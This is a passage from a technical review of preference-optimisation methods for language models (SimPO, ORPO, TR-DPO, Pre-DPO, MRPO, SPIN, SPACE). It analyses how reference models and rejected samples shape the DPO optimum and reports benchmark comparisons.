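Suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −160, and the rejected one has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −100. The chosen answer's total log-probability is lower by 60, but its average per token is higher, at −0.8 against −1.0. With β = 2.5 and γ = 1, typical settings for SimPO, the expression inside σ is 2.5 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.5, and the gradient weight is σ(0.5) = 0.62. The weight falls below one half when the chosen answer's per-token average is higher by more than γ/β = 0.4.

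This loss has no term that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues attribute the low KL divergence they measured to a small learning rate, varied preference data and the robustness of pretrained models. These are properties of the training run, so a developer who changes the run can lose them. Length normalisation also matters, because without it their models drifted towards longer and worse answers, much like the policy with no reference model in the study by Liu and colleagues.

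In one comparison on AlpacaEval 2, SimPO scored 21.5% and DPO 15.1% when starting from the Mistral 7B base model, 32.1% and 26.8% from the instruct version, and 44.7% and 40.3% from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But *RainbowPO* (2024) lists three differences between the methods (length normalisation, the target margin and the missing reference model). The comparison changes all three at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the reference model.

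Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, found a less regular pattern after tuning both SimPO and DPO. SimPO led by 34.7% to 24.8% on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, while DPO led by 52.2% to 51.7% on the instruct version and by 36.3% to 33.8% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The instruct models had written their own training pairs, in which the two answers were much closer in length than in UltraFeedback. Pan and colleagues suggest that length normalisation therefore had less to correct. That can't be the whole explanation, because SimPO also beat DPO on self-written pairs in Meng and colleagues' experiments. Length normalisation doesn't require dropping the reference model. Wu and Echarghaoui divide DPO's log-ratios by answer length in all their runs, citing an earlier finding that this improves on ordinary DPO.

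### ORPO: supervised training with a mild penalty

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) also removes the separate supervised stage. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) show a weakness of that stage by training a small model, OPT-350M, only on chosen answers. The probability of the rejected answers rose as well, because supervised training teaches the general style of the data and rejected answers share much of it.

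Their loss adds a preference term to the supervised one:

−log P(y_w|x) − λ log σ(log[odds(y_w|x) / odds(y_l|x)]), with odds = P/(1 − P).

P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For the pair above, P is e^(−0.8) = 0.45 for the chosen answer and e^(−1) = 0.37 for the rejected one. The odds are 0.82 and 0.58, their ratio is 1.40, and the weight of the preference term is 1/(1 + 1.40) = 0.42. Multiplying by λ = 0.1 reduces this to 0.04, and a further factor of 1/(1 − P) in the gradient less than doubles it. The supervised term has a weight of 1, so ORPO is mostly supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. This also regularises the policy by keeping it close to the chosen answers instead of an earlier model, so the quality of those answers matters more than in DPO.

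Hong and colleagues report a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 12.2% for their best ORPO-trained Mistral model, against 11.0% for Zephyr, which was trained using DPO with β = 0.1. On the length-controlled score, Liu and colleagues put ORPO at 14.7%, above Zephyr's 13.4% but below the 16.25% that DPO reaches at β = 0.01. Meng and colleagues found ORPO and DPO nearly level, at 14.7% and 15.1%. ORPO's advantage is the training stage and second model it saves, rather than better answers.

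### Moving references in DPO

TR-DPO (trust region DPO) keeps a reference model but updates it during training. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried two rules. The hard update copies the policy's parameters into the reference model every τ steps. The soft update mixes them in after every step:

reference parameters ← α · policy parameters + (1 − α) · old reference parameters.

A reset makes Δ_ref equal to Δ_θ, so every pair's gradient weight returns to one half. Pairs that had stopped contributing, including those with premature satisfaction, contribute again. The curvature of the loss also recovers. It is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which rises from 0.105 at a weight of 0.119 to 0.25 after a reset. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that earlier harmful changes to a policy are hard to reverse when it is on a flat part of the loss.

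However, if training converges before each reset, resets are equivalent to a weaker penalty. The first stage ends at a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), and each later stage multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After k stages the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(kr/β), which is the optimum for the original reference model with β/k. In the three-answer example, the policy moves from (0.42, 0.32, 0.26) after one stage to (0.65, 0.24, 0.10) after two, as it would if β were halved. Any benefit of resets beyond that of a smaller β has to come from the course of training.

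Gorbatovski and colleagues looked for such a benefit by varying β for both DPO and TR-DPO on Pythia 2.8B. Quality was similar when the policies were close to the starting model. At larger KL divergences, GPT-4 rated the TR-DPO models' answers higher than those of DPO models at the same divergence. This suggests that lowering β is not a full substitute for updating the reference model, though the ratings cover only 150 provocative prompts.

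The soft update is more drastic than its name implies. With α = 0.6, the reference model trails the policy by less than one training step on average, so all pairs keep a weight near one half. Pan and colleagues likewise note that frequent updates make the weights more uniform. Almost nothing is left of the original penalty. (In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes for the TRL training library, mixing happens only every set number of steps, which preserves more of it.)

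On the benchmarks, TR-DPO usually helped:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: DPO | Soft update | Hard update | Arena-Hard: DPO | Soft update | Hard update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% | 15.9% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% | 32.6% | 34.7% | 32.4% |

Gorbatovski and colleagues took their DPO scores from the SimPO paper instead of training their own baseline. Yuan and colleagues got 24.3% with DPO on the same base model and data, and using that score would cut the largest gain over DPO from about 9 points to 3. Results on the task-specific tests, dialogue and summarisation, were also mixed. With Pythia models of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, TR-DPO won more comparisons than it lost in eight of twelve settings, and the four exceptions were all in the two larger models.

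### Resetting or removing the penalty in reinforcement learning

Long reinforcement learning runs have a similar problem. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover later methods, training with checkable rewards tends to stall after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL penalty outweighs the reward. To address this, ProRL, a 2025 recipe for prolonged training, periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and resets the optimizer.

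In *Scaling Up RL*, a related report from NVIDIA, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe such a run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instructions for about 16,000 GPU-hours. They used GRPO with β = 0.0001 and reset the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Their clearest evidence for resetting comes from early in training, when scores on Codeforces programming problems fell sharply as the first run continued unchanged, while a second run with the same settings and a reset kept improving.

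Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the reference model, since each reset also cleared the optimizer's state. Later resets also came with new data, changed rewards or more samples per prompt. At β = 0.0001, a KL divergence of 1,000 lowers the reward by only 0.1, so the optimizer restart may have mattered as much as the new reference model.

Other recipes from 2025 drop the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* cites DAPO, VAPO, DeepCoder and Skywork's reasoning models, whose developers argue that a policy naturally moves far from its starting point as it learns long chains of reasoning. The NVIDIA team replies that this mostly applies to base models without supervised fine-tuning. Their starting model could already reason coherently, so they saw a reason to keep the policy near it.

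They also kept the penalty to prevent entropy collapse, in which the policy settles on a narrow range of answers and stops exploring. In their test, plain GRPO with no penalty collapsed early. A small penalty reduced the problem, but so did DAPO's change to clipping, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. The penalty is therefore not required to preserve variety, though the final recipe uses both.

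Without a reference model, training must be kept stable in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* lists among the substitutes clipping and dynamic sampling, which skips prompts whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. Clipping limits how far each update moves the policy from its last version, but not how far the policy moves in total over thousands of updates. Whether that movement is safe depends mainly on how reliable the reward is.

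### Pre-DPO: training twice from the same start

Pre-DPO changes the reference model once. Pan and colleagues train the starting model with DPO or SimPO, use the result as the reference model, and then run DPO from the original starting model on the same data.

Because the policy and the reference model now differ at the start, the pairs no longer begin with equal weights. With β = 0.1, a pair whose margin rose by 20 in the first run starts the second with a weight of σ(2) = 0.88, while a pair whose margin fell by 10 starts with σ(−1) = 0.27. The second run therefore concentrates on pairs that the model could learn in the first, which fits the finding of Gao and colleagues that difficult pairs can do harm. HyPO does nearly the opposite, adding weight to pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly.

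The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores improved in all eight comparisons:

| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO after DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO after SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 10.5% | 12.5% | 13.1% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruct | 36.3% | 39.3% | 33.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 24.8% | 27.4% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 52.2% | 53.3% | 51.7% | 54.6% |

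Because Pre-DPO doubles the training, Pan and colleagues also ran ordinary DPO for two passes on the 3B models. That gave 11.0% and 35.2%, below Pre-DPO's 12.5% and 39.3%, so the extra training alone does not explain the gain.

A weaker penalty does not explain it either. If both DPO runs converged, the final policy would be proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β₁ + r/β₂), where π_ref is the starting model. For the Llama base model, the best settings were β₁ = 0.005 and β₂ = 0.05, which are equivalent to a single β of about 0.0045. This is close to β₁, so the second run barely changes the target policy, and the different pair weights are the more plausible cause.

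How much this helps in general is uncertain. Liu and colleagues already tried the same procedure on mistral-7b in 2024, and the score rose only from 16.24% to 16.75%, an increase within sampling error. Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback in two and trained the reference model on the same half as the policy. This improved on DPO by 2.3 points on one half and 0.2 on the other.

### Several reference models at once

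Several good reference models might help more than one. The natural objective replaces the single KL term with a weighted sum, Σ α_k KL(π ‖ π_k), whose weights α_k add to one. This sum is the average of log π − Σ α_k log π_k under π, so it acts like a KL term with a single reference model proportional to the product of the π_k, each raised to the power α_k. In the DPO loss, Δ_ref becomes the weighted average of the individual reference margins.

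Le, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, instead maximise a lower bound on this objective. Their method, MRPO, combines the reference models by a harmonic mean, 1/(Σ α_k/π_k). If two equally weighted models give an answer probabilities of 0.2 and 0.02, the exact solution uses 0.063 (before rescaling) and MRPO uses 0.036. The models' log-probabilities for a long answer can differ by tens of units, and the harmonic mean then depends almost entirely on the model that gives the answer the lowest probability. To limit this effect, MRPO keeps the added models' log-probabilities within a band around those of the policy's starting model. It also gives more weight to whichever model has the largest absolute margin on a pair.

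MRPO, with two reference models and policies of about 7 billion parameters, ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO on three small datasets, by 0.3 to 6.5 points. But the pairs are ranked by the implicit reward, which includes the combined reference model, so a better second reference model can raise accuracy without improving the policy's text. Le and colleagues also report more direct evidence, a 13.7% advantage in GPT-4's judgements of helpfulness.

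In December 2025, Wu and Echarghaoui tested the idea with seven reference models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and a policy of 0.5 billion. Their objection that MRPO's weights depend on the training labels is not quite right, because an absolute margin is the same whichever answer the labeller picked. Their results point to a more serious flaw, that a reference model can rank a pair wrongly by a large margin. Phi-3-Medium, the least reliable of the seven at ranking pairs, had the largest margins and so received most of the weight under two of their own schemes that, like MRPO, give more weight to confident models.

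The paper proposes four new weighting strategies, based on validation accuracy, validation confidence, recent batches, and trial and error. All of them beat MRPO's original weights, but for six of the seven reference models, ordinary DPO with that model alone beat nearly every mixture. The exception was a sum of DPO losses weighted by validation accuracy, which did better on UltraFeedback. However, another passage of the paper lists that method among those that failed to train on UltraFeedback.

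Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the reference model mainly serves as a check on coherent language and that the choice of model matters little. This conflicts with the failure of mistral-v0.2 as a reference model for tulu-2-7b. Length normalisation may explain the difference, since it shrinks the gaps between reference margins. Their study is also narrow. It used 5,000 training pairs, three to five random seeds and little tuning, and it did not test the text the policies wrote.

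### Which reference model to choose

The experiments support different choices for different situations, and none of them involves a policy larger than 12 billion parameters.

| Situation | Choice the evidence favours | Policy sizes tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Keep the starting model as reference and try β of 0.01 to 0.02 first (Liu and colleagues) | 1.5B, 7B |
| A stronger model is available | Use it only if it is closely related to the policy, with β near 1 (Liu and colleagues) | 7B |
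| Chosen and rejected answers differ greatly in length | Normalise by length, as SimPO does; dropping the reference model is optional (Meng and colleagues; Pan and colleagues) | 3B to 9B |
| No budget for a separate supervised stage | ORPO (Hong and colleagues) | 125M to 7B |
| DPO stalls at a low β | Hard updates of the reference model (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | 2.8B to 12B |
| Budget for two DPO runs | Pre-DPO instead of a second pass (Pan and colleagues) | 3B, 7B |
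| Several candidate reference models | Pick one by validation (Wu and Echarghaoui), though two did better in the tests of Le and colleagues | 0.5B, 7B |
| Long reinforcement learning from a model that already reasons well | A very small KL penalty with resets (*Scaling Up RL*) | 1.5B |

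## What the rejected samples teach the model

Unlike replacing the reference model, replacing the rejected samples changes the training pairs, and the effect depends on how each pair got its label. If a labeller compares the two answers in every pair, the source of the answers does not affect DPO's optimum, given enough pairs.

Many datasets have no such labeller. The developer takes the chosen samples from one source, such as a stronger model, and the rejected samples from another, such as the model in training. The labels then record only where each sample came from, and the optimum depends on both sources.

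### The DPO optimum as a ratio

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out this optimum. For a given prompt, draw the chosen sample from π_w and, independently, the rejected sample from π_l. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β).

They prove this by setting the derivative of the loss to zero. A shorter proof uses a step from Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*. Take any two different answers, a and b. The data contain a as chosen and b as rejected with frequency π_w(a)π_l(b), and the reverse with frequency π_w(b)π_l(a). Write s for the ratio π_w/π_l. Dividing both frequencies by π_l(a)π_l(b) shows that a is the chosen answer in a fraction

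s(a) / [s(a) + s(b)] = σ(ln s(a) − ln s(b))

of these pairs. The DPO loss scores a prediction of this fraction, and it is lowest when the prediction is exact:

β ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − β ln[π(b)/π_ref(b)] = ln s(a) − ln s(b).

The policy above meets this condition for every two answers at once, so it minimises the whole loss.

The proof assumes unlimited data, a policy flexible enough to represent the result, and a nonzero probability for every answer under both π_w and π_l. It does not assume that preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, because independent draws produce pairs that follow one with scores ln s.

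Labelled pairs usually violate the independence assumption, however, because a labeller's choice depends on both answers. In the first three-answer example, the labeller produced π_w = (0.28, 0.33, 0.39) and π_l = (0.12, 0.27, 0.61). The ratio formula then gives (0.40, 0.32, 0.28) at β = 1, while the true DPO optimum is (0.42, 0.32, 0.26).

The same policy also maximises the RLHF objective with ln(π_w/π_l) as the reward, which is the average reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. This reward measures how much more typical an answer is of the chosen samples than of the rejected ones, which may differ from its quality. If the chosen samples come from a stronger model that opens most of its answers with a greeting, and the rejected ones come from a weaker model that rarely does, opening with a greeting raises an answer's reward.

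### Three answers, several rejected distributions

The reference model still assigns probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to answers A, B and C, and the chosen samples follow π_w = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

| Rejected distribution | β | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Same as π_ref | 1 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 1 | (0.49, 0.44, 0.06) |
| Same as π_ref | 2 | (0.34, 0.32, 0.34) |
| Same as π_ref | 0.5 | (0.77, 0.18, 0.05) |
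| Same as π_ref | 0.1 | A has more than 99.9% |
| Same as π_w | any | (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) |

When the rejected samples come from the reference model and β = 1, their distribution cancels with the reference model's, and the policy matches the distribution of the chosen samples. In the second row, B is no more common among the chosen samples than before, and its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.44 only because it rarely appears among the rejected samples.

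Pan, Cai and colleagues describe how this happens during training. DPO raises an answer's probability when the answer wins more of its recorded comparisons than the current policy predicts. At the start of training, the prediction is always 50%. If the rejected samples come from π_ref, B wins exactly half of its comparisons with other answers, so DPO neither raises nor lowers its probability. If they are drawn with probabilities (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) instead, B wins 79% of those comparisons, so DPO raises its probability.

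Pan, Cai and colleagues conclude from the formula that the quality of the chosen samples limits what DPO can achieve, since it would be unreasonable to expect a model to write much better answers than those it learns from. That holds in the first row of the table. With a smaller β, however, the optimal policy concentrates more heavily than the chosen distribution on whatever the chosen samples contain more often than the rejected ones. At β = 0.5 it gives A 77% of the time, compared with 50% in the chosen samples. Developers normally use a β of 0.1 or below, where training time is more likely than the formula to limit the result.

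The quality of the rejected samples often matters little. If two rejected distributions differ only on answers that are rare among the chosen samples, they can give similar ratios, because the ratio for those answers is small in both cases. This is true only if each kind of bad answer is common enough among the rejected samples. Suppose π_w = (0.5, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01), where the last two answers are bad, and the reference model is uniform. At β = 1, rejected samples with distribution (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) reduce the probability of each bad answer to about 0.25%. With distribution (0.1, 0.1, 0.79, 0.01), the fourth answer still has a probability of 9%, because it is no more common among the rejected samples than among the chosen ones.

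### The ideal rejected distribution

The formula also works in reverse. Given a target policy π*, solving for the rejected distribution that leads DPO to it gives π_l ∝ π_w · (π_ref/π*)^β. Won and colleagues assume that the chosen samples come from the reference model, which makes this

π_l(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [π_ref(y)/π*(y)]^β.

They justify the assumption by noting that developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the chosen samples first. They also prove that no other rejected distribution leads to π* if the data cover every answer.

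Suppose the target is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and β = 1. The formula gives a rejected distribution of about (0.05, 0.18, 0.77). Dividing π_ref by this distribution and multiplying by π_ref again gives values in the proportions 0.5 : 0.3 : 0.2, as required. The chosen samples here are no better than the reference model's ordinary output, yet DPO reaches a better policy. All of the improvement comes from rejecting worse samples, so the quality of the chosen samples does not strictly limit the quality of the trained policy.

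The ideal distribution changes a lot with β. For the same target at β = 0.1, it is (0.18, 0.29, 0.53), close to the reference model. Using the more extreme (0.05, 0.18, 0.77) at that β would give A more than 99.9% of the probability. This helps with a disagreement that Won and colleagues describe, in which some researchers want a large quality gap between the two answers and others want a small one. Under this formula, the right gap depends on β and on how far the target is from the reference model.

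Their synthetic test used 32 possible answers in place of text. They drew the reference model's logits (unnormalised log-probabilities) at random, made the target a sharper or flatter version of the reference model, and constructed the rejected distribution to satisfy the formula at β = 1. They then trained policies on the resulting pairs with DPO and four other losses, including SimPO and ORPO, and searched widely over the other losses' settings. DPO came closest to the target, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two fell towards zero.

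This confirms the algebra, but the test data were built to suit DPO's loss, so it does not show that DPO is better on real data. Won and colleagues tested real data by training Mistral 7B on two instruction datasets, with and without π_ref in the loss. The version with π_ref scored higher with a reward model, which they take as evidence that real preferences have the required structure. But they only tried β from 0.02 to 0.2. When Liu and colleagues removed the reference model from the DPO loss, the best β was 100, so the version without π_ref may have been badly tuned.

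Won and colleagues also argue that the condition on the rejected samples is realistic. They claim it is equivalent to an ordering in which the margin grows from the rejected distribution to the reference model to the target. Their proof treats two preference probabilities as equal when both are close to 1, but margins of 10 and 20 both give probabilities above 0.9999, so the ordering can hold without the ratios matching.

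A developer cannot sample from the ideal distribution directly because its formula contains π*, the policy that training is supposed to find. Won and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest approximating π* in rounds with the help of strong teacher models. Alternatively, substituting π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β) turns the formula into π_l ∝ π_ref · exp(−r). A developer with a good reward model could then sample answers from the reference model and keep the low-reward ones more often, but DPO was meant to remove the need for a reward model.

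### Contrasts that are too easy

Before DPO, Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced noise-contrastive estimation for models whose probabilities are hard to normalise. The method learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell real samples from an equal number of samples from a known noise distribution. For the best possible classifier, the log-odds that a sample y is real are ln[p(y)/q(y)], where p is the real distribution and q is the noise distribution. Since q is known, these log-odds determine p.

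In DPO, the rejected samples act as the noise. The main difference is that DPO compares two samples with each other instead of classifying each one separately, so it learns the ratio only up to a constant factor. Normalising the policy then determines that factor.

With unlimited data, any noise that covers every answer will do. With limited data, noise that is too easy to recognise teaches little about fine differences. Suppose the chosen samples follow (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a classifier has to learn how the ratio π_w/π_l differs between A and B, the two better answers. If it has a separate score for each answer, it simply learns the log of the ratio of the counts. With n samples from each side, the variance of the estimated difference is about

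[1/0.5 + 1/0.3 + 1/π_l(A) + 1/π_l(B)] / n.

Reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 1,400 samples from each side when the rejected samples come from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). It takes about 20,500 when they come from (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), because A and B rarely appear among the rejected samples. Yet the classifier sorts 89% of samples correctly in the second case, compared with 65% in the first. High accuracy at telling chosen from rejected samples therefore doesn't show that the policy has learned which good answer is better.

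DPO makes such errors worse because it divides the learned log-ratio by β. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 becomes an error of 1 in the policy's log-probabilities, which changes the relative probability of A and B by a factor of 2.7.

The problem is harder with real text, because the two sources almost never produce the same answer and the model has to generalise from shared features. If every rejected answer is in the wrong language, the policy can bring the loss near zero by learning only which language to use. The gradient weights then shrink on all the pairs, including those from which it could have learned something else.

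Rejected samples drawn from the same distribution as the chosen ones are also of no use, as the last row of the table shows. The useful range lies between these extremes and shifts as the policy improves. Rejected answers that the starting model could barely distinguish from the chosen ones may be far too easy for the trained model.

### Self-play fine-tuning

One way to keep the contrast close is to let the model supply its own rejected samples. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, do this with a method called SPIN. It needs no preference labels, only the example answers from supervised fine-tuning:

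1. The current model π_t writes an answer to each prompt in the dataset.
2. The dataset's answer becomes the chosen sample and the model's answer the rejected one.
3. Training with a DPO-type loss, with π_t as the reference model, produces π_{t+1}.
4. The new model replaces π_t as both the reference model and the source of rejected samples, and the process repeats.

In one example from the SPIN paper, the starting model was asked how people in Southampton commute and gave exact percentages that it had probably made up. The dataset's answer cited a lack of current data and named buses as historically the most popular choice. After one round of SPIN, the model described the available transport without giving percentages.

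With π_l and π_ref both equal to π_t, the ratio formula becomes

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t · (p_data/π_t)^(1/β),

where p_data is the distribution of the dataset's answers. Chen, Deng and colleagues derive the same rule, writing λ for β. Once π_t equals p_data, the ratio is 1 for every answer and the model has no reason to change. They prove that this is where SPIN stops, and they acknowledge that a fixed dataset therefore caps the result.

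They also take the update rule as confirmation that SPIN converges to p_data, but if each round reaches its exact optimum, this holds only when β is above 0.5. Each such round multiplies the log-ratio between the policy and p_data by 1 − 1/β, apart from a constant. At β = 2 the gap halves each round, and at β = 1 it closes in one round. At β = 0.5 the log-ratio changes sign but keeps its size, so the policy alternates between two distributions. In the three-answer example, with p_data = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), it goes from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (0.77, 0.18, 0.05) and back. Below 0.5 the swings grow. Real training rounds end long before the exact optimum, which limits the overshoot, and Chen, Deng and colleagues advise raising β as the policy gets close to the data.

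Their experiments started from a version of Mistral 7B already fine-tuned on UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated with OpenAI models, and reused 50,000 of its prompts. Over four rounds, the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32 and the last two together about 1. Training longer on the first round's samples raised the score less than a second round did, so new rejected samples mattered. Further supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset added less than 1%.

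That last comparison is puzzling because supervised fine-tuning also has p_data as its optimum. One possible explanation is that, when β is small, the optimum of a SPIN round overshoots the dataset's distribution, towards whatever distinguishes the dataset's answers from the model's own, while ordinary supervised training doesn't overshoot in this way.

### Why self-play can become unstable

Later work found SPIN less steady. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on a similar set of benchmarks, and its average score peaked at iteration 2 and then fell. They attribute the drop to SPIN's loss. When the model's answer is identical to the dataset's, the two terms in the loss cancel, so the loss is constant and every policy is optimal. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) makes the same argument.

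The argument is right for a pair of identical answers, but it does not carry over to a model that has matched the data. Two draws from the same distribution usually differ. For any two answers a and b, the data then contain both orders equally often, and the average loss on them is

½[−ln σ(z) − ln σ(−z)],

where z is the difference between their implicit rewards. This is lowest at z = 0, so the loss still favours leaving the policy where it is. (Wang and colleagues write SPIN's loss as one loss minus another, which would be constant at this point. Chen, Deng and colleagues apply a single loss to the difference between the rewards.) More plausible causes are the overshoot at small β and the fact that the useful signal fades as the policy nears the data while the sampling noise does not.

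Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called SPACE, which uses noise-contrastive estimation with answers from the model's previous version as the noise. Each answer gets its own classification loss, so the rewards for dataset answers and model answers each have a definite target value. When Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B were trained with SPACE, the largest gains were from 37.7% to 46.0% on GSM8K and from 23.6% to 35.9% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. SPACE with 50,000 dataset answers also did better than supervised fine-tuning with 200,000.

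Wang and colleagues attribute SPACE's stability to its separate losses for the two kinds of answer. But their loss also has no β, and its optimum in every round is p_data itself, as in SPIN with β = 1. That would prevent the overshoot even without separate losses.

### Rejected samples from the current policy

SPIN renews the rejected samples once per round. Pan, Cai and colleagues show that DPO nearly turns into supervised fine-tuning if a developer renews them at every step and keeps the chosen samples fixed. The gradient on a pair is −β · w · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)], where w is the pair's gradient weight. When β is small and the policy has not moved far, w is close to ½ for every pair and can be factored out of the average. The rejected part then depends only on the average of ∇log π(y_l|x) over samples from π itself, which is zero for the same reason that subtracting an average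 reward does not bias a policy gradient. This leaves −(β/2) times the average of ∇log π(y_w|x), which is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen samples, scaled by β/2.

The next term in the expansion of w brings in the reference model. To this order, the loss is roughly

(β/2) · [supervised loss + (β/2) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)],

with a small correction to the weight of the supervised part. The approximation is good while the implicit rewards of the two answers differ by less than about 1, a limit that long answers can soon pass at β = 0.1.

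The ratio formula shows where such training settles without any assumption that β is small. Putting the current policy in place of π_l gives π ∝ π_ref · (π_w/π)^(1/β), and solving for π gives

π ∝ π_w^(1/(1+β)) · π_ref^(β/(1+β)).

In the three-answer example at β = 0.1, drawing fresh rejected samples from the policy gives probabilities of (0.47, 0.31, 0.22), close to the chosen distribution of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Drawing them once from the reference model would instead push the probability of A above 99.9%. Fresh samples prevent this because A appears more often among the rejected samples as the policy learns to produce it.

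Pan, Cai and colleagues tested the prediction on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had only undergone supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, the chosen sample was whichever of five answers a reward model scored highest. They trained one group of models on these answers with supervised fine-tuning, and another with DPO, using β = 0.1 and rejected samples from the current policy. The scores are averages over three runs.

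| Training data and test | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO with on-policy rejected samples |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 35.8% | 37.6% |
| UltraFeedback: IFEval | 74.1% | 74.5% |
| UltraFeedback: GSM8K | 79.5% | 79.7% |
| Open Assistant 2: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Open Assistant 2: IFEval | 71.5% | 71.8% |
| Open Assistant 2: GSM8K | 78.7% | 78.6% |

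The starting model scored 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2. Training on UltraFeedback raised that score by 24.9 points with DPO and by 23.1 points with supervised fine-tuning alone. The 1.8-point difference is only weak evidence that the rejected samples helped, because Pan, Cai and colleagues report no measure of variation between runs and used different learning rates for the two methods.

The result depends on using fixed chosen samples that come from outside the policy. When the policy generates both answers and a judge picks the better one, the chosen distribution improves along with the policy, and supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers is no longer a substitute for preference fine-tuning.

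## Evidence on the quality, gap and source of the compared samples

A developer who builds a preference dataset decides how good the chosen samples are, how much worse the rejected ones are, and which models generate them. These properties are hard to vary separately, because improving the chosen sample also widens the gap to the rejected one and often means using a different model. In 2025, two groups tried to separate the effects, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. One concluded that the quality of the chosen samples matters most, and the other concluded that the gap does.

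### Five quality tiers

Pan, Cai and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the Llama 3.1 model in their comparison of DPO with supervised fine-tuning. They sorted the same five answers per prompt, drawn from the two public datasets and from Mistral models, into tiers from best to worst by reward-model score. They then ran DPO on pairs from two tiers at a time. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs.

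| Chosen tier over rejected tier | Reward gap, UltraFeedback | Win rate, UltraFeedback | Win rate, Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best over worst | 7.61 | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best over low | 3.97 | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best over medium | 3.25 | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best over high | 2.29 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High over worst | 5.32 | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium over worst | 4.36 | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low over worst | 3.64 | 25.8% | 15.2% |
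| No preference training | – | 12.7% | 12.7% |

On UltraFeedback, training on "best over high" pairs scores 2.7 points more than training on "high over worst" pairs, although the reward gap is less than half as large. Raising the chosen samples from low to best adds 10.7 points. Lowering the rejected samples from high to worst adds only 2.9, even though this change covers more of the reward scale.

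In Pan, Cai and colleagues' experiments on UltraFeedback, scores on AlpacaEval 2, IFEval and MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge) all rise slightly at every step as the rejected samples get worse. The researchers write that performance follows no steady trend, which is true on Open Assistant 2 but not on UltraFeedback.

### Matched gaps

In the tier experiment, higher-quality chosen samples also had wider gaps from the rejected ones. Pan, Cai and colleagues therefore built four UltraFeedback datasets that combined higher- or lower-quality chosen samples with large or small gaps, and two more that kept the same chosen samples but changed the rejected ones.

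| Dataset | Mean chosen score | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean of MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen, large gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% | 74.3% |
| The same chosen samples, smaller gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% | 74.2% |
| Better chosen, small gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% | 73.0% |
| The same chosen samples, larger gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% | 73.3% |
| Worse chosen, large gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% | 72.1% |
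| Worse chosen, small gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% | 71.0% |

With the gap nearly constant, better chosen samples add 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the gap is large and 7.1 when it is small. With identical chosen samples, a wider gap adds 1.4 and 0.8 points. These differences are close to the standard deviations that Gorbatovski and colleagues reported on this benchmark, so the effect of the gap is barely distinguishable from noise. (The paper also credits the gap with 3.0 to 4.6 points in a comparison that it describes as holding chosen quality constant. The chosen scores in that comparison differ by 0.58 and 1.44, so it mixes the two effects.)

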